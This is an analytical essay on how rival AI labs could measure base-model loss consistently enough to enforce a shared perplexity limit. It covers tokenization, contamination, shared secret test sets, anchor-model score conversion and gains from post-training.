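The tokenizer always picks one way to split a text into tokens, called the standard or canonical tokenization, and a perplexity test normally scores only that one. But the model also gives some probability to other ways of splitting the same text. The text's full probability, or marginal likelihood, is the sum over all the splits, including the standard one. Suppose the model gives the single token "Celsius" a probability of 0.400 and the other 63 ways of splitting the word a combined 0.005. The standard score for the word is 0.916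 nats, while the full probability of 0.405 corresponds to 0.904 nats. Scoring only the standard tokenization can therefore overstate the loss but never understate it.

*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the standard tokenization was in practice the most likely one, and that its probability was very close to that of the text as a whole. The researchers also proved that probabilistic reasoning over all tokenizations is computationally hard, so anyone who wants the text's total probability has to estimate it from a sample. Limited computing power kept the researchers from testing larger models.

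The gap seems to grow on unfamiliar text. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) sampled 128 tokenizations of each document and found a significant difference, particularly on text unlike the model's training data. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) describes the earlier result as a negligible change on familiar text and a 0.9 to 1.9 per cent improvement in perplexity on other text, such as scientific articles. It also cautions that this might not carry over to models with BPE tokenizers, because the earlier work used a different kind. To check, it applied a sampling method to GPT-2 and BLOOM, both tiny by current standards.

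A fall of 0.9 to 1.9 per cent in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.009 to 0.019 nats. That is about half to nearly all of the width of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, 0.68 to 0.70. But the 2021 figures are per word, and a word often contains several tokens, so the effect per token would be smaller. The difference between two labs' scores would also change only by the difference between their gaps. For a shared test, it seems reasonable to score the standard tokenization and have each lab estimate the gap on a sample of files. The estimate would matter most for a lab that deliberately trains its models on varied tokenizations, since those models would give more probability to the non-standard ones.

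### Models that work directly on bytes

A model that reads and predicts single bytes has only one way to encode a text, so this gap disappears. Its loss is in nats per byte, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits per byte. In the million-byte example, such a model with the same total loss would report 0.225 nats per token, because each of its tokens is one byte. A limit of 0.70 nats per token would have stopped its developer long before that point, although the model predicts the text no better than the other two do.

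Byte models used to be weaker or much more expensive to train, but researchers can now convert existing token models. The most radical conversion, described in *One Byte, One Token* (November 2026), reduces the vocabulary of a model with 27 billion weights to the 256 possible byte values. The original model already had an entry for each byte, so the difficulty lies in the continued training. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) used about 125 billion bytes of text to teach byte models to imitate token models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, and the byte models kept most of the originals' performance. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) also came close to the capabilities of token models, using a two-stage conversion.

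These conversions would be a poor way to measure a token model under a limit. They change the weights, so the score would measure the converted model, and a poor score could come from the conversion. They also take time. *One Byte, One Token* puts the training for Bolmo's conversion at about 49 billion tokens, and a lab that wanted to track its loss during pretraining would have to repeat the conversion for every checkpoint.

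Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, derive probabilities for the next byte or character from a model's probabilities for tokens. Their method needs no training and works with any model that predicts text from left to right with a BPE tokenizer. The model still works on tokens internally. Their main aim was to fix the problems that arise when a text stops partway through a token. Tokenizers often attach a space to the start of the following word, for example, so a prompt that ends with a space can lead to a poor continuation. Code has the same problem because its tokens often don't line up with the syntax.

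For a whole file, dividing each model's total loss by the number of bytes is enough. Byte-level probabilities are useful if a test must start or stop scoring at an exact place, such as a function's opening bracket, that falls inside one model's token but between two of another's.

All of this applies only to models that predict what comes next. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) explains that perplexity and bits per byte work for any such model, whatever its architecture, but cannot be applied directly to a masked model, which learns to fill in gaps. A lab that switched to another kind of model would need a separate rule.

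### What the model sees before it predicts

Two labs can convert their scores correctly and still disagree about the same model because they ran the test differently. One difference is whether they count the first token, which the model must predict with no context except, in many cases, a start-of-text marker that it saw at the beginning of documents in training. Suppose a file has 500 tokens, the first has a loss of 8 nats and the others average 0.76. The average loss is about 0.775 if the lab counts the first token and 0.760 if it doesn't. On a test set with many short files, this choice alone could account for most of the gap between 0.70 and 0.68. Labs also need a rule for the end of the file, because predicting an end-of-text marker adds to the loss but the marker has no bytes in the file.

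A file's score also depends on what the model reads before it. A function call is much easier to predict if the model has just read the function's definition. One lab might score each file alone, and another might feed in a whole project in order. Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things.

Context length is the amount of earlier text a model can use for each prediction. More context generally lowers the loss, and a limit in tokens gives some models more text than others. At the rates in Playcode's file, 8,000 tokens hold about 34,000 characters for a GPT-5.x model and fewer than 20,000 for the newest Claude tokenizer. A model that reads bytes would get 8,000 bytes. A fair comparison sets the context length in bytes, at a value every model can handle.

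A model has to read a file longer than its context in sections, or windows. With separate windows, it starts afresh at each boundary and predicts the next tokens with hardly any context. With overlapping windows, it rereads some earlier text first, and the lab scores only the new part. Suppose a model's loss averages 0.90 on tokens with fewer than 1,000 tokens of context and 0.76 on the rest. Separate windows of 2,000 tokens give a loss of 0.83. If each window moves forward by 1,000 tokens, and the lab scores only the second half of every window after the first, the loss on a very long file approaches 0.76. The gap of 0.07 exceeds five months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, and it comes from running the same model over nearly twice as many tokens.

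Whitespace causes a different problem because it changes the number of bytes. Programmers indent code with spaces or tabs, and a good model predicts indentation almost perfectly. Suppose 150,000 of the million bytes in the earlier example are indentation spaces, and somebody replaces every four with one tab. The file shrinks to 887,500 bytes. If the total loss stays at 225,000 nats, the score rises from 0.325 to 0.366 bits per byte, although the model predicts the program as well as before. The labs therefore have to use identical files, including tabs and line endings, and count the bytes in the originals. If a tokenizer cleans up the text before splitting it into tokens, that count may include characters the model never had to predict.

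The labs also have to average their results in the same way. If a file of 1,000 bytes scores 0.60 bits per byte and one of 9,000 bytes scores 0.30, the mean of the two scores is 0.45, but the total loss divided by the total bytes is 0.33. The choice matters more when a test covers many kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), for example, built a benchmark from 546 domains of English and code, and a single score for all of them would depend on the weight of each domain.

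### What a shared protocol would have to fix

A lab could choose any of these settings to shift its score in its favor, so the labs would need to agree on them before anyone ran the test. The rules below are one workable set.

| Setting | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Files | Use identical bytes, with no changes to encoding, tabs or line endings |
| Unit | Divide total loss in bits by the bytes in the original files, and report at least three decimal places |
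| Tokenization | Score each tokenizer's standard version, and estimate the gap to the full probability on a sample |
| Start of a file | Supply a start-of-text marker if the model had one in training, and count the first token |
| End of a file | Leave the end-of-text marker out of the total |
| Text before a file | Supply none, or give every model the same files in the same order |
| Context length | Set a maximum in bytes, and round down to whole tokens |
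| Windows | Fix the overlap in bytes, and score every token exactly once |
| Averaging | Pool all files by length, or publish a weight for each group |
| Model | Name the checkpoint, its stage in the learning-rate schedule and the numerical precision of the run |

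## Which text should rival labs be tested on?

Rival labs should score their models on the same files. If two labs each used 400 files of their own, chance alone could easily put their scores 0.02 apart, which is the full width of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, 0.68 to 0.70. The best source is probably a collection of recent text and code that a third party selects, keeps secret and replaces regularly. Public test sets end up in training data. The labs' own code is private, but each lab's models are likely to predict their own company's code better than a rival's.

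| Shared test | Contamination | Secrecy | Representativeness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | High risk, growing with every copy on the web | None, so anyone can check a score or train on the text | Open to inspection, but dates quickly | Low |
| Text published after every model's training cutoff | Low for current models, high for the next ones | None once the files are announced | Recent, but limited to what people publish | Low, but recurs with every round |
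| Secret set held by a third party | Low while the secret holds | High, if the holder is trustworthy | Depends on choices that outsiders can't inspect | Highest |
| Private code from several labs | Low for rivals, hard to rule out for the contributor | Partial, since each lab knows its own share | Narrow, covering the work of a few AI companies | Little money, but exposes trade secrets |

### What Paloma showed about averages

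*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is one of the broadest public test sets, with about 124 million tokens from 16 sources. The text is divided into 546 domains by labels such as academic field, programming language or Reddit forum. The sources include Wall Street Journal articles from 1989, Wikipedia, research papers, code in 100 programming languages and posts from the message board 4chan.

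To find out whether a model that improves on average improves on every domain, they trained six models with a billion weights each, changing only the training text. Larger models and longer training helped on nearly all domains. But for models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, perplexity on some domains did not improve consistently as they trained on more text.

The most extreme result involved two overlapping collections of academic papers. The same model had a perplexity of 14 on one and 391,171 on the other, or 2.64 and 12.88 nats per token. Magnusson and colleagues warn that such differences can come from how someone cleaned and formatted a collection, rather than from the writing itself. If 1 per cent of a test changed from text like the easier collection to text like the harder one, that model's average loss would rise by 0.10 nats per token, five times the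 width of Pachocki's range. No leading model of 2026 should fail this badly, but much smaller oddities would still matter.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that a few very common tokens account for most of the loss. Two models could therefore have the same average loss even if one is much better at predicting rare tokens, such as an unusual function name.

Whoever writes the limit has to decide which domains count. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results only for code. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki says of the abilities he expects below 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". That is a reason to include other text, since progress in biology, for example, might barely affect a model's loss on software. However, Ivanov got similar results from code, web text and mixed data, which suggests that the choice may matter little. But the correlation was sometimes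 weaker between individual datasets, and two scores can correlate strongly and still differ by 0.02 for a particular lab.

### Paloma's rules, and the exception for code

Under Paloma's five rules, researchers should remove test text from the training data, keep the training data in the same order where possible, take large enough samples of every domain, use one vocabulary and run the test in the same way. Magnusson and colleagues preferred a common tokenizer and used bits per byte only for models that already had different tokenizers, as rival labs' models do. They scored each document on its own and cut long documents into non-overlapping windows.

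To find leaked text, they used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for quickly checking whether a string is probably on a list. They deleted every training document containing a paragraph that exactly matched a test paragraph. They ignored paragraphs with fewer than 13 words and symbols combined, because short strings often match by coincidence.

They did not apply this procedure to code, because code consists almost entirely of short lines that recur in many files, so an exact match is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular program. They therefore left code out of their main comparison of the six models. This is a serious gap for a limit based on code. The labs would need another method, such as comparing whole functions after standardising the variable names, and would have to agree on how similar two functions must be to count as copies.

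### What a leak does to the score

Contamination lowers the loss because the model can recall the text. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a public set of mathematics problems. A single copy pushed the loss below the irreducible error they had estimated for clean training data (E in the earlier formula), which should be impossible for a model that hasn't seen the answers. Their largest model had 344 million weights. Leading models are far larger, which makes memorising easier, but they are also trained on far more other text, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

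A small leak could decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model would have a loss of 0.70 on a clean test but has memorised 3 per cent of the text so well that its loss there is almost zero. Its overall loss drops to about 0.68.

OpenAI has abandoned one public test, SWE-bench Verified, because of contamination. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, where the fixes are also public. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores on the Verified version increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. The benchmark measures success at tasks instead of loss, but a perplexity test built from public repositories would be open to the same contamination.

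Training on leaked test text improves a lab's score on a benchmark, but under a perplexity limit it would make the lab stop sooner than a rival with an equally good model. Labs would therefore have strong reason to keep the test out of their training data, and some reason to remove too much. A lab that deleted every project resembling the test files would raise its loss on them, and could call this careful decontamination. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but he concedes that a lab could raise it fairly trivially by deliberately sabotaging its model on a given dataset. A public test set therefore exposes labs to accidental leaks and lets a dishonest lab target exactly the text its model needs to do badly on.

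### Recent text and secret text

A model can't have memorised text written after its training data ended. A test of several labs' models therefore has to use text newer than their latest cutoff date. Ivanov's nine datasets meet this condition for the open-weight models he compared, so the approach is practical.

The date of publication isn't always the date of writing, though, since a project uploaded last week may contain files copied from 2019. Labs' training data also ends at different times. If one lab's data ends in March and another's in September, and the test uses text from October onward, the second lab's model has been trained on six more months of new software. It will probably predict the text a little better even if the two models are otherwise equal. It's debatable whether that advantage is a difference in capability, but a perplexity limit would count it as one.

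Copyright is also an obstacle. Ivanov published his scraping scripts but not the text they collected, and says running them again may not produce identical data. A shared test needs identical bytes, so its organisers would have to choose text with a permissive licence or pay for the rights.

The main drawback is that recent public text doesn't stay out of training data. A set collected in December 2026 works for a model whose training data ends in November, but the model's successor may have been trained on all of it.

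A third party can slow this down by keeping the test set secret. The cheapest way is to pick a few hundred files from the millions that people publish each month. Labs could still train on those files by accident, but they couldn't single them out. A safer but more expensive way is to use unpublished text. The third party could license code from banks, hospitals and engineering firms, or pay programmers to write it. If each file cost $500 (an invented figure), 400 files would cost $200,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Keeping the files secret while labs' models run on them would be harder than paying for them.

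Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the files are typical, contain duplicates or happen to suit one lab, so they have to trust the holder's judgment. The holder could reduce this problem by publishing its selection rules in advance, along with the share of each language and type of text.

### Why the labs' own code is a poor common test

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own code, which is a sensible choice for following one company's progress. It is plentiful and hard to scrape, and they don't need anyone's permission to use it. It is also relevant to the danger that worries Kaplan, because AI systems that build their own successors would have to write this kind of software.

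Using one lab's private code as the common test would treat the labs unequally. Every company has its own ways of naming variables, handling errors and laying out files, and its programs call internal libraries that outsiders haven't seen. A model trained on the contributing lab's older code will have learned these habits and may have learned the libraries in detail, even if the lab kept the test files out of training. A rival's model has to infer them from the test file. The contributing lab's model would therefore probably have a lower loss on this code, although the size of the effect would have to be measured.

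AI-written code adds to the problem. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. A test built from that month's code would consist largely of one competitor's output, and there is a mathematical reason to expect Claude to predict it better than other models do. If model q writes a text by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected loss of another model p on that text is

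expected loss of p = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the unpredictability of q's choices, which is also q's expected loss on the text. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much p's probabilities differ from q's. It is never negative, so no model can have a lower expected loss than the author on the author's own text.

Suppose that "result" and "output" would be equally good names for a variable at some point in a program. Model q chooses "result" 70 per cent of the time, and model p chooses it 40 per cent of the time. On code written by q, the average loss at this point is 0.61 nats for q and 0.79 for p. If such a choice came up once in every 20 tokens and the models agreed everywhere else, q's loss would be about 0.009 nats per token lower than p's. This difference, due only to naming preferences, is nearly half the width of Pachocki's range.

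This arithmetic describes an idealised case, so the effect on either company's published loss is an inference. Finished products write the code from instructions, often after long reasoning, while the test scores a base model that is given neither. People also edit the code afterwards. The labs could measure the effect by using their version-control records to separate human-written from AI-written files, then scoring both groups with their own and other companies' models.

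If a lab's models are familiar with the test text, they look closer to the limit than equally capable rivals, so each lab would want the test to contain mostly other companies' code. One remedy is to leave out a lab's own code when scoring its models. With four labs, two of them could then be compared on code from the other two. This works less well if engineers at those other companies use Claude or ChatGPT to write their code. Recent public text has the same problem because it contains a growing amount of AI output.

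Renewing a private test set can also create a false trend. If a lab replaces human-written files from 2023 with AI-written ones from 2026, its loss may fall even though its models haven't improved. OpenAI avoids this error within its own curve by using one fixed snapshot.

### How many files are enough?

Any test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a different score. For n files chosen independently, the usual size of this error, called the standard error, is

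standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the files' mean losses, a measure of how much they vary. The figures below are illustrative. They assume 400 files with equal weight, a standard deviation of 0.30 between files, and a standard deviation of 0.04 for the difference between two models on the same file.

| What is compared | Calculation | Standard error | Margin at 95 per cent confidence |
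|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 0.30 / √400 | 0.015 | ±0.029 |
| Two labs' scores on different texts | √(0.015² + 0.015²) | 0.021 | ±0.042 |
| Two models' scores on the same files | 0.04 / √400 | 0.002 | ±0.004 |

If rival labs are tested on separate texts, the standard error is slightly larger than the width of the 0.68 to 0.70 range. That equals about seven weeks of progress at the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain estimate for OpenAI in 2026. Testing the labs on the same files reduces the standard error to a tenth of the range's width.

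Testing both models on the same files helps so much because most of the variation in scores comes from the files. A dense numerical routine is hard for both models and a standard configuration file is easy for both, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each file removes most of this variation. To reach the same precision with separate texts, each lab would need 45,000 files instead of 400. A secret set can therefore be fairly small, which keeps its cost down, as long as everyone uses it.

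The number of tokens is a poor guide to precision. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source, after observing that variance shrank in larger samples. But a million tokens from 400 files provide a sample of only 400 files, and files from the same project resemble one another. If the sample contained 20 files from each of 20 projects, and losses within a project had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error of one score would rise from 0.015 to about 0.026. Code from a single company is an extreme case, because adding more of it reveals nothing about software written elsewhere.

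The small size of OpenAI's held-out set is less worrying for its own trend than it sounds, because every model was tested on the same files. If the set behaved like the one in the example, the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be noise, while the gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model would be more than 14 standard errors. If the test favors newer models, adding more files would not correct that bias.

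A limit, however, compares a model's loss with a number. If the labs define the limit as a loss of 0.70 on these 400 files, every lab is tested on the same files against the same number, so there is no sampling error unless someone replaces the files.

### Replacing the text without moving the limit

No test set can stay in use for long. Public files spread, and secret ones may leak a little each time somebody uses them. Programming languages and libraries also change, so a set from 2026 would become less representative of the software people write each year. But a new set of 400 files could easily be 0.03 harder or easier than the old one by chance, which would make a limit of 0.70 stricter or looser.

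The solution is to score the same model on both sets. Suppose a reference model has a loss of 0.74 on the old set and 0.77 on the new one. The new files are 0.03 harder, so the limit moves from 0.70 to 0.73. A lab whose model scores 0.72 on the new set has crossed the limit. Without the adjustment, it could keep training until it reached 0.70, which would take about seven weeks at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

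This link is much more precise than a comparison of unrelated texts. The remaining error comes from how the lab's model and the reference model differ on each set. It is 0.002 for each of the old and new sets, or about 0.003 combined. If the holder renewed the set every month and used a different reference model each time, the error would grow to about 0.007 after a year.

Using one reference model throughout would prevent this build-up but cause a different problem. As the test text gets newer, an old model predicts it less well than current models do, so each new set looks harder than it is for them. The limit would gradually rise and become stricter. A contaminated reference model has the same effect. If the model in the example had memorised part of the old set and scored 0.70 on it instead of 0.74, the new files would appear 0.07 harder and the limit would move to 0.77. The holder therefore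 needs recent reference models that have seen neither set, and has to make the link before the old set leaks.

Adding a fixed amount also assumes that the gap between strong and weak models is the same on the new text as on the old. Two reference models of different strength can test this. If they are 0.10 apart on the old set and 0.12 apart on the new one, the limit has to be rescaled as well as shifted. The research group Epoch AI deals with a related problem in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which links benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one of them. Epoch describes the work as an early attempt, and its index covers tests that differ far more than two batches of code would.

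A third party could manage this by keeping two sets in use at a time. Every six months, for example, it would bring in a new set, score the current models on both sets, publish the adjusted limit and retire the older set. It could then release the retired files so that outsiders could rescore any model they had access to and judge whether the files had been selected fairly.

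## Could each lab keep its own test text and convert the scores?

Each lab could keep its test text private and convert its scores to a common scale, but the converted scores would be too imprecise to decide whether a lab had crossed a limit. They would be good enough to compare how fast the labs are improving and to warn that one is getting close to the limit. The conversion relies on anchor models, whose weights anyone can download. Every lab scores the same anchors on its own code, and the results show which loss on one lab's text corresponds to which loss on another's.

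### How anchor models link two scales

Suppose two labs each score three anchors.

| | Loss on lab A's text | Loss on lab B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest anchor | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Middle anchor | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Strongest anchor | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Limit | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Each anchor's loss on lab B's text is 0.8 times its loss on lab A's, so a limit of 0.70 at A becomes 0.56 at B. If lab B's newest base model scores 0.60, equivalent to 0.75 at A, it is still above the limit and the lab can keep training.

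The factor of 0.8 is the ratio of the two labs' values of u in the earlier formula, loss = E + u × R. The labs can find it without knowing E or R. The line through the anchors passes through zero in this example, but it doesn't have to. If lab B's files contained random identifiers that added 0.10 to every model's loss, the anchors would score 1.06, 0.90 and 0.82 on those files, and the limit would be 0.66. Two anchors are enough to draw a straight line, and a third gives some indication of whether the relation is straight.

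Each lab has to correct for the anchors' different tokenizers, for example by using bits per byte. OpenAI could keep familiar figures like 0.70 by dividing every anchor's total loss by the number of tokens OpenAI's own tokenizer produces. Sampling error shrinks, as it does with a shared test, because each lab scores the anchors and its own models on the same files.

Ivanov's study of open-weight models shows that the scoring is practical, although he could use only models whose developers had released the base version, which limits the choice of anchors. He found weaker correlations between single datasets, and a company's codebase is closer to a single dataset than to a mix, so scores converted between labs may be less reliable.

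Even a very strong correlation leaves some error. At a correlation of 0.99, models' losses typically differ from the fitted line by about 14 per cent of their standard deviation. The three anchors' losses at lab B have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the typical error would be about 0.017. If lab A's scale were OpenAI's, Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would be only 0.016 wide at lab B, slightly less than the typical error.

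### The limit lies beyond the best anchor

The strongest anchor in the example scores 0.90 at lab A, and the limit is 0.70. The anchors cover a range of 0.30, and the conversion extends the line another 0.20 beyond them, with no model to check it against. Real limits would usually have the same problem, because they are meant to stop models stronger than today's, while an anchor has to be an existing model that its developer was willing to give away.

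Extending a straight line is also only one option. Researchers who study how losses on different datasets are related usually fit a shifted power law:

L_B ≈ K × (L_A − E_A)^κ + E_B

L_A and L_B are one model's losses on the two texts, E_A and E_B are the lowest losses that such models could reach on them, and K and κ (kappa) are constants fitted to the data. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. In the invented example where the same three models seemed to improve steadily on one text but slow down on the other, κ was 2.

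The table shows what happens if κ is slightly above or below 1. All three versions pass exactly through the weakest and strongest anchors, and E_A is set at 0.50.

| κ | Predicted loss of the middle anchor at lab B (measured: 0.800) | Limit at lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.803 | 0.539 |
| 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.560 |
| 1.2 | 0.797 | 0.578 |

A test on a few hundred files could hardly detect a miss of 0.003, so the anchors don't show which version is right. But the highest and lowest limits are 0.039 apart. That gap would be nearly four months of progress for lab B if it were improving at OpenAI's 2026 rate, converted to lab B's scale.

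Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the anchors' scores. Companies often copy open-source libraries into their own codebases, and an open-weight model may have memorised them. If memorisation lowered the strongest anchor's score at lab B from 0.72 to 0.70, the best-fitting straight line would put the limit at about 0.534, so an error of 0.02 in one anchor would loosen the limit by 0.026. The labs should therefore remove copied public code from their test sets before scoring the anchors.

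As developers release stronger open-weight models, the labs could add them as anchors and refit the line. But each refit would move lab B's limit, and a model trained in good faith might then violate it. The agreement would have to specify in advance which version of the conversion applies to a training run that has already started.

### Training data changes the relation

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, is an early study of these relations. It examines how a developer who has trained models on one dataset can predict results on another. The usual method is to fit a new scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training. The researchers found that combining a few runs on the new data with the old results could give better predictions. One comparison used only eight runs on ProofPile 2, a collection of mathematical text.

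That study used a single architecture and training recipe, whereas rival labs differ in both. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) extended the work to more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained models of about 420 million weights with two architectures: Llama, a transformer like most large language models, and Mamba, which carries forward a compressed summary of the preceding text. They also added published models, and compared models that differed in one respect, such as training data or tokenizer, to see whether these still fell on the same curve. The shifted power law generally fitted well, though less well for some models early in training.

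Training data had by far the largest effect. The table shows some of the results for models trained on about 8 billion tokens from one of three collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages), or a version of the Pile (a mix of many kinds of sources).

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 |
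| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and on the Pile differ by only 0.03 on FineWeb-Edu but by 1.30 on the Pile. If lab A tested on FineWeb-Edu and lab B on the Pile, no formula could predict both models' scores at lab B from their scores at lab A. This is an extreme case, because two AI companies' codebases probably have much more in common than these collections do. But the conversion fails because one model is tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, and the same may be true when a lab tests its models on its own code. Small changes to the training data can matter too, since models trained on the Pile and on a version with duplicates removed fell on slightly different curves.

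Each set of training data needs its own curve, because E_A and E_B in the formula are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, and it presumably differs from the anchors' data. Scoring the anchors gives the anchors' curve, but each lab's models may lie on a different one.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the effect of changing the architecture as limited. That is fair for planning a training run, but a limit needs more precision. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on that dataset but differ by 0.13 on the Pile, or about 3 per cent. The leading labs' models have much lower losses, so the absolute error would probably be smaller, but 3 per cent of a loss of 0.70 is still 0.02.

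The tokenizer made only a minor difference once the researchers converted the losses to bits per byte. One group of published models deviated, perhaps because they use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. A lab's unusual tokenizer is therefore a much smaller obstacle to conversion than its secret training data.

Model size had a negligible effect, which suggests that a lab could use small models to get around the secrecy. It could train a few on the same mix of data as its main model and let a rival or a third party score them on the rival's text. Those scores, paired with the lab's own scores for the same models, would trace the curve for its training data. This would be cheap for a leading lab. However, the lab would have to hand over models trained on secret data, which might reveal some of that data. The results also may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Mayilvahanan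 and colleagues think it unlikely that size would change the relation, but larger models memorise more, so small ones could understate how well the main model predicts its own company's code.

### What the anchors cannot reveal about the labs' own models

The anchor models come from outside both companies, so their scores don't show how much a lab's own models gain from familiarity with that lab's code. Suppose this familiarity lowers the loss of lab A's model by 0.02 on A's text and the loss of lab B's model by 0.04 on B's text.

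Lab A then reaches its limit of 0.70 with a model whose general skill matches that of an outsider's model scoring 0.72 on the same text. Lab B reaches its limit of 0.56 with a model whose general skill matches that of an outsider's model scoring 0.60 on B's text, which converts to 0.75 on A's scale. Lab B therefore has to stop with the weaker model, and the difference of 0.03 is about ten weeks of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. The effects would cancel only if they were equally large after conversion, for example 0.020 at A and 0.016 at B.

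The anchors may not be neutral either. An open-weight model trained on text written by Claude would probably predict Claude-written code better than its general skill would suggest. Anthropic's test text would then look easier than it is for other models, and the conversion would set Anthropic's limit too low, allowing Anthropic to train for longer.

### Scoring each other's models

The labs could measure this familiarity by scoring each other's models as well as their own. In the following example, the last column divides lab B's figures by 0.8 to put them on lab A's scale.

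| | Loss on lab A's text | Loss on lab B's text | Lab B's figure on A's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 0.74 | 0.624 | 0.78 |
| Lab B's model | 0.80 | 0.576 | 0.72 |

When each model is tested on its own lab's text, lab B appears to be ahead, with 0.72 against 0.74. When each is tested on the other lab's text, lab A is ahead, with 0.78 against 0.80. Familiarity with the text seems to lower lab A's score by 0.04 and lab B's by 0.08. The scores on the rival's text are fairer to compare, although they still depend on the anchors for the factor of 0.8. If a third lab took part, its models could be much better anchors for the other two, because they would be close to the limit and unfamiliar with either codebase.

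According to oaoage, Anthropic's internal capability index already includes scores for OpenAI's finished products GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. But a benchmark needs only a model's answers, whereas a perplexity test needs the probability that the base model gave to every token, which a company can't get by using a rival's chatbot. To run the test, one lab has to give the other its model or its test text, unless they bring the model and the text to a secure facility that neither lab controls.

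If lab B sends its weights to lab A, it gives away its most valuable asset, because lab A could copy the model or train it further. If lab A sends its files to lab B, it exposes private code, and lab B could train on the files, which would ruin the test. The results can also reveal information about lab B's model. With the model's probabilities for every token, lab A could train its own model to imitate it. A single total for the whole test set would reveal far less, but totals for each file would show which kinds of programming lab B's model is good at.

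Mutual scoring would also produce two reports on each model from labs with opposing motives, since a lab has a motive to report a high loss for its own model and its rival has a motive to report a low one. If the two figures agreed after conversion, they would therefore be better evidence together than either would be alone. If the figures disagreed, a third party would have to find out whether the cause was the conversion, familiarity with the text or a false report.

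### What Anthropic has offered to share

Kaplan wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". According to oaoage, a site whose articles Claude writes, Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. The site doesn't specify which data, and the plan as described doesn't commit Anthropic to exchanging models or test text.

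Anchor scores would be an easy place to start. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published contain only their own models. If both companies scored the same ten open-weight base models on their private code and published the results, outsiders could make a first estimate of the conversion. Neither company would have to reveal any code or anything new about its own models. The scores would also show how far the best anchors are from the labs' latest models, and therefore how much of the conversion would be extrapolation.

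### What a converted score could be used for

Converted scores would be most useful for comparing trends. In the example, a fall of 0.04 at lab B equals a fall of 0.05 at lab A, so the labs could compare their rates of progress. A model's familiarity with its lab's text doesn't affect the trend if it stays constant, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If a lab began to train on much more of its own code, that familiarity would increase and distort the trend.

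A converted score could not show whether a lab had complied with a limit, or rank two labs whose models were close. Suppose lab B reports 0.57. That score is within the limit if the relation is a straight line, but over it if κ is 1.2. Lab B might also have scored 0.61 without its familiarity with the code. A lab that wanted to continue could choose the most favourable reading without misreporting any numbers.

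The labs could still use converted scores to decide when a stricter test is necessary. For example, they might agree that a lab must take a test on shared text if its converted score comes within 0.10 of the limit on lab A's scale. For lab B, this would apply at scores of 0.64 or lower. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, this margin would give more than seven months' warning before the limit, which is enough time to arrange the shared test and leaves room for conversion errors.

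## Can a lab stay within the limit while its models keep improving?

A lab can stay within a perplexity limit and still release better models every year. The limit covers only the base model, so the lab can improve its post-training and let its products compute for longer before they answer. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss has grown about half as fast as capability overall. A lab could also appear to comply by reporting a higher loss than its base model can achieve. Careful scoring rules make that harder, but slowing the gains from post-training would require a separate limit on what finished models can do.

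### How a model improves without a lower loss

In reinforcement learning, the lab gives a model a problem, collects many attempts, scores each one and adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. A model that solves a programming problem in one attempt out of five might solve it in four out of five afterwards. The lab saved the base model as a checkpoint before this training began, so the base model and its loss don't change.

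A lab can also get better results without more training by using more computation when the model runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts at a problem, and a program can check the answers. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The product costs ten times as much to run, but its weights are the same.

Reasoning models such as o1 instead use the computation for a long chain of thought, which reinforcement learning trains them to use better. This fits the METR hypothesis, reported by Techkoll, about long outputs.

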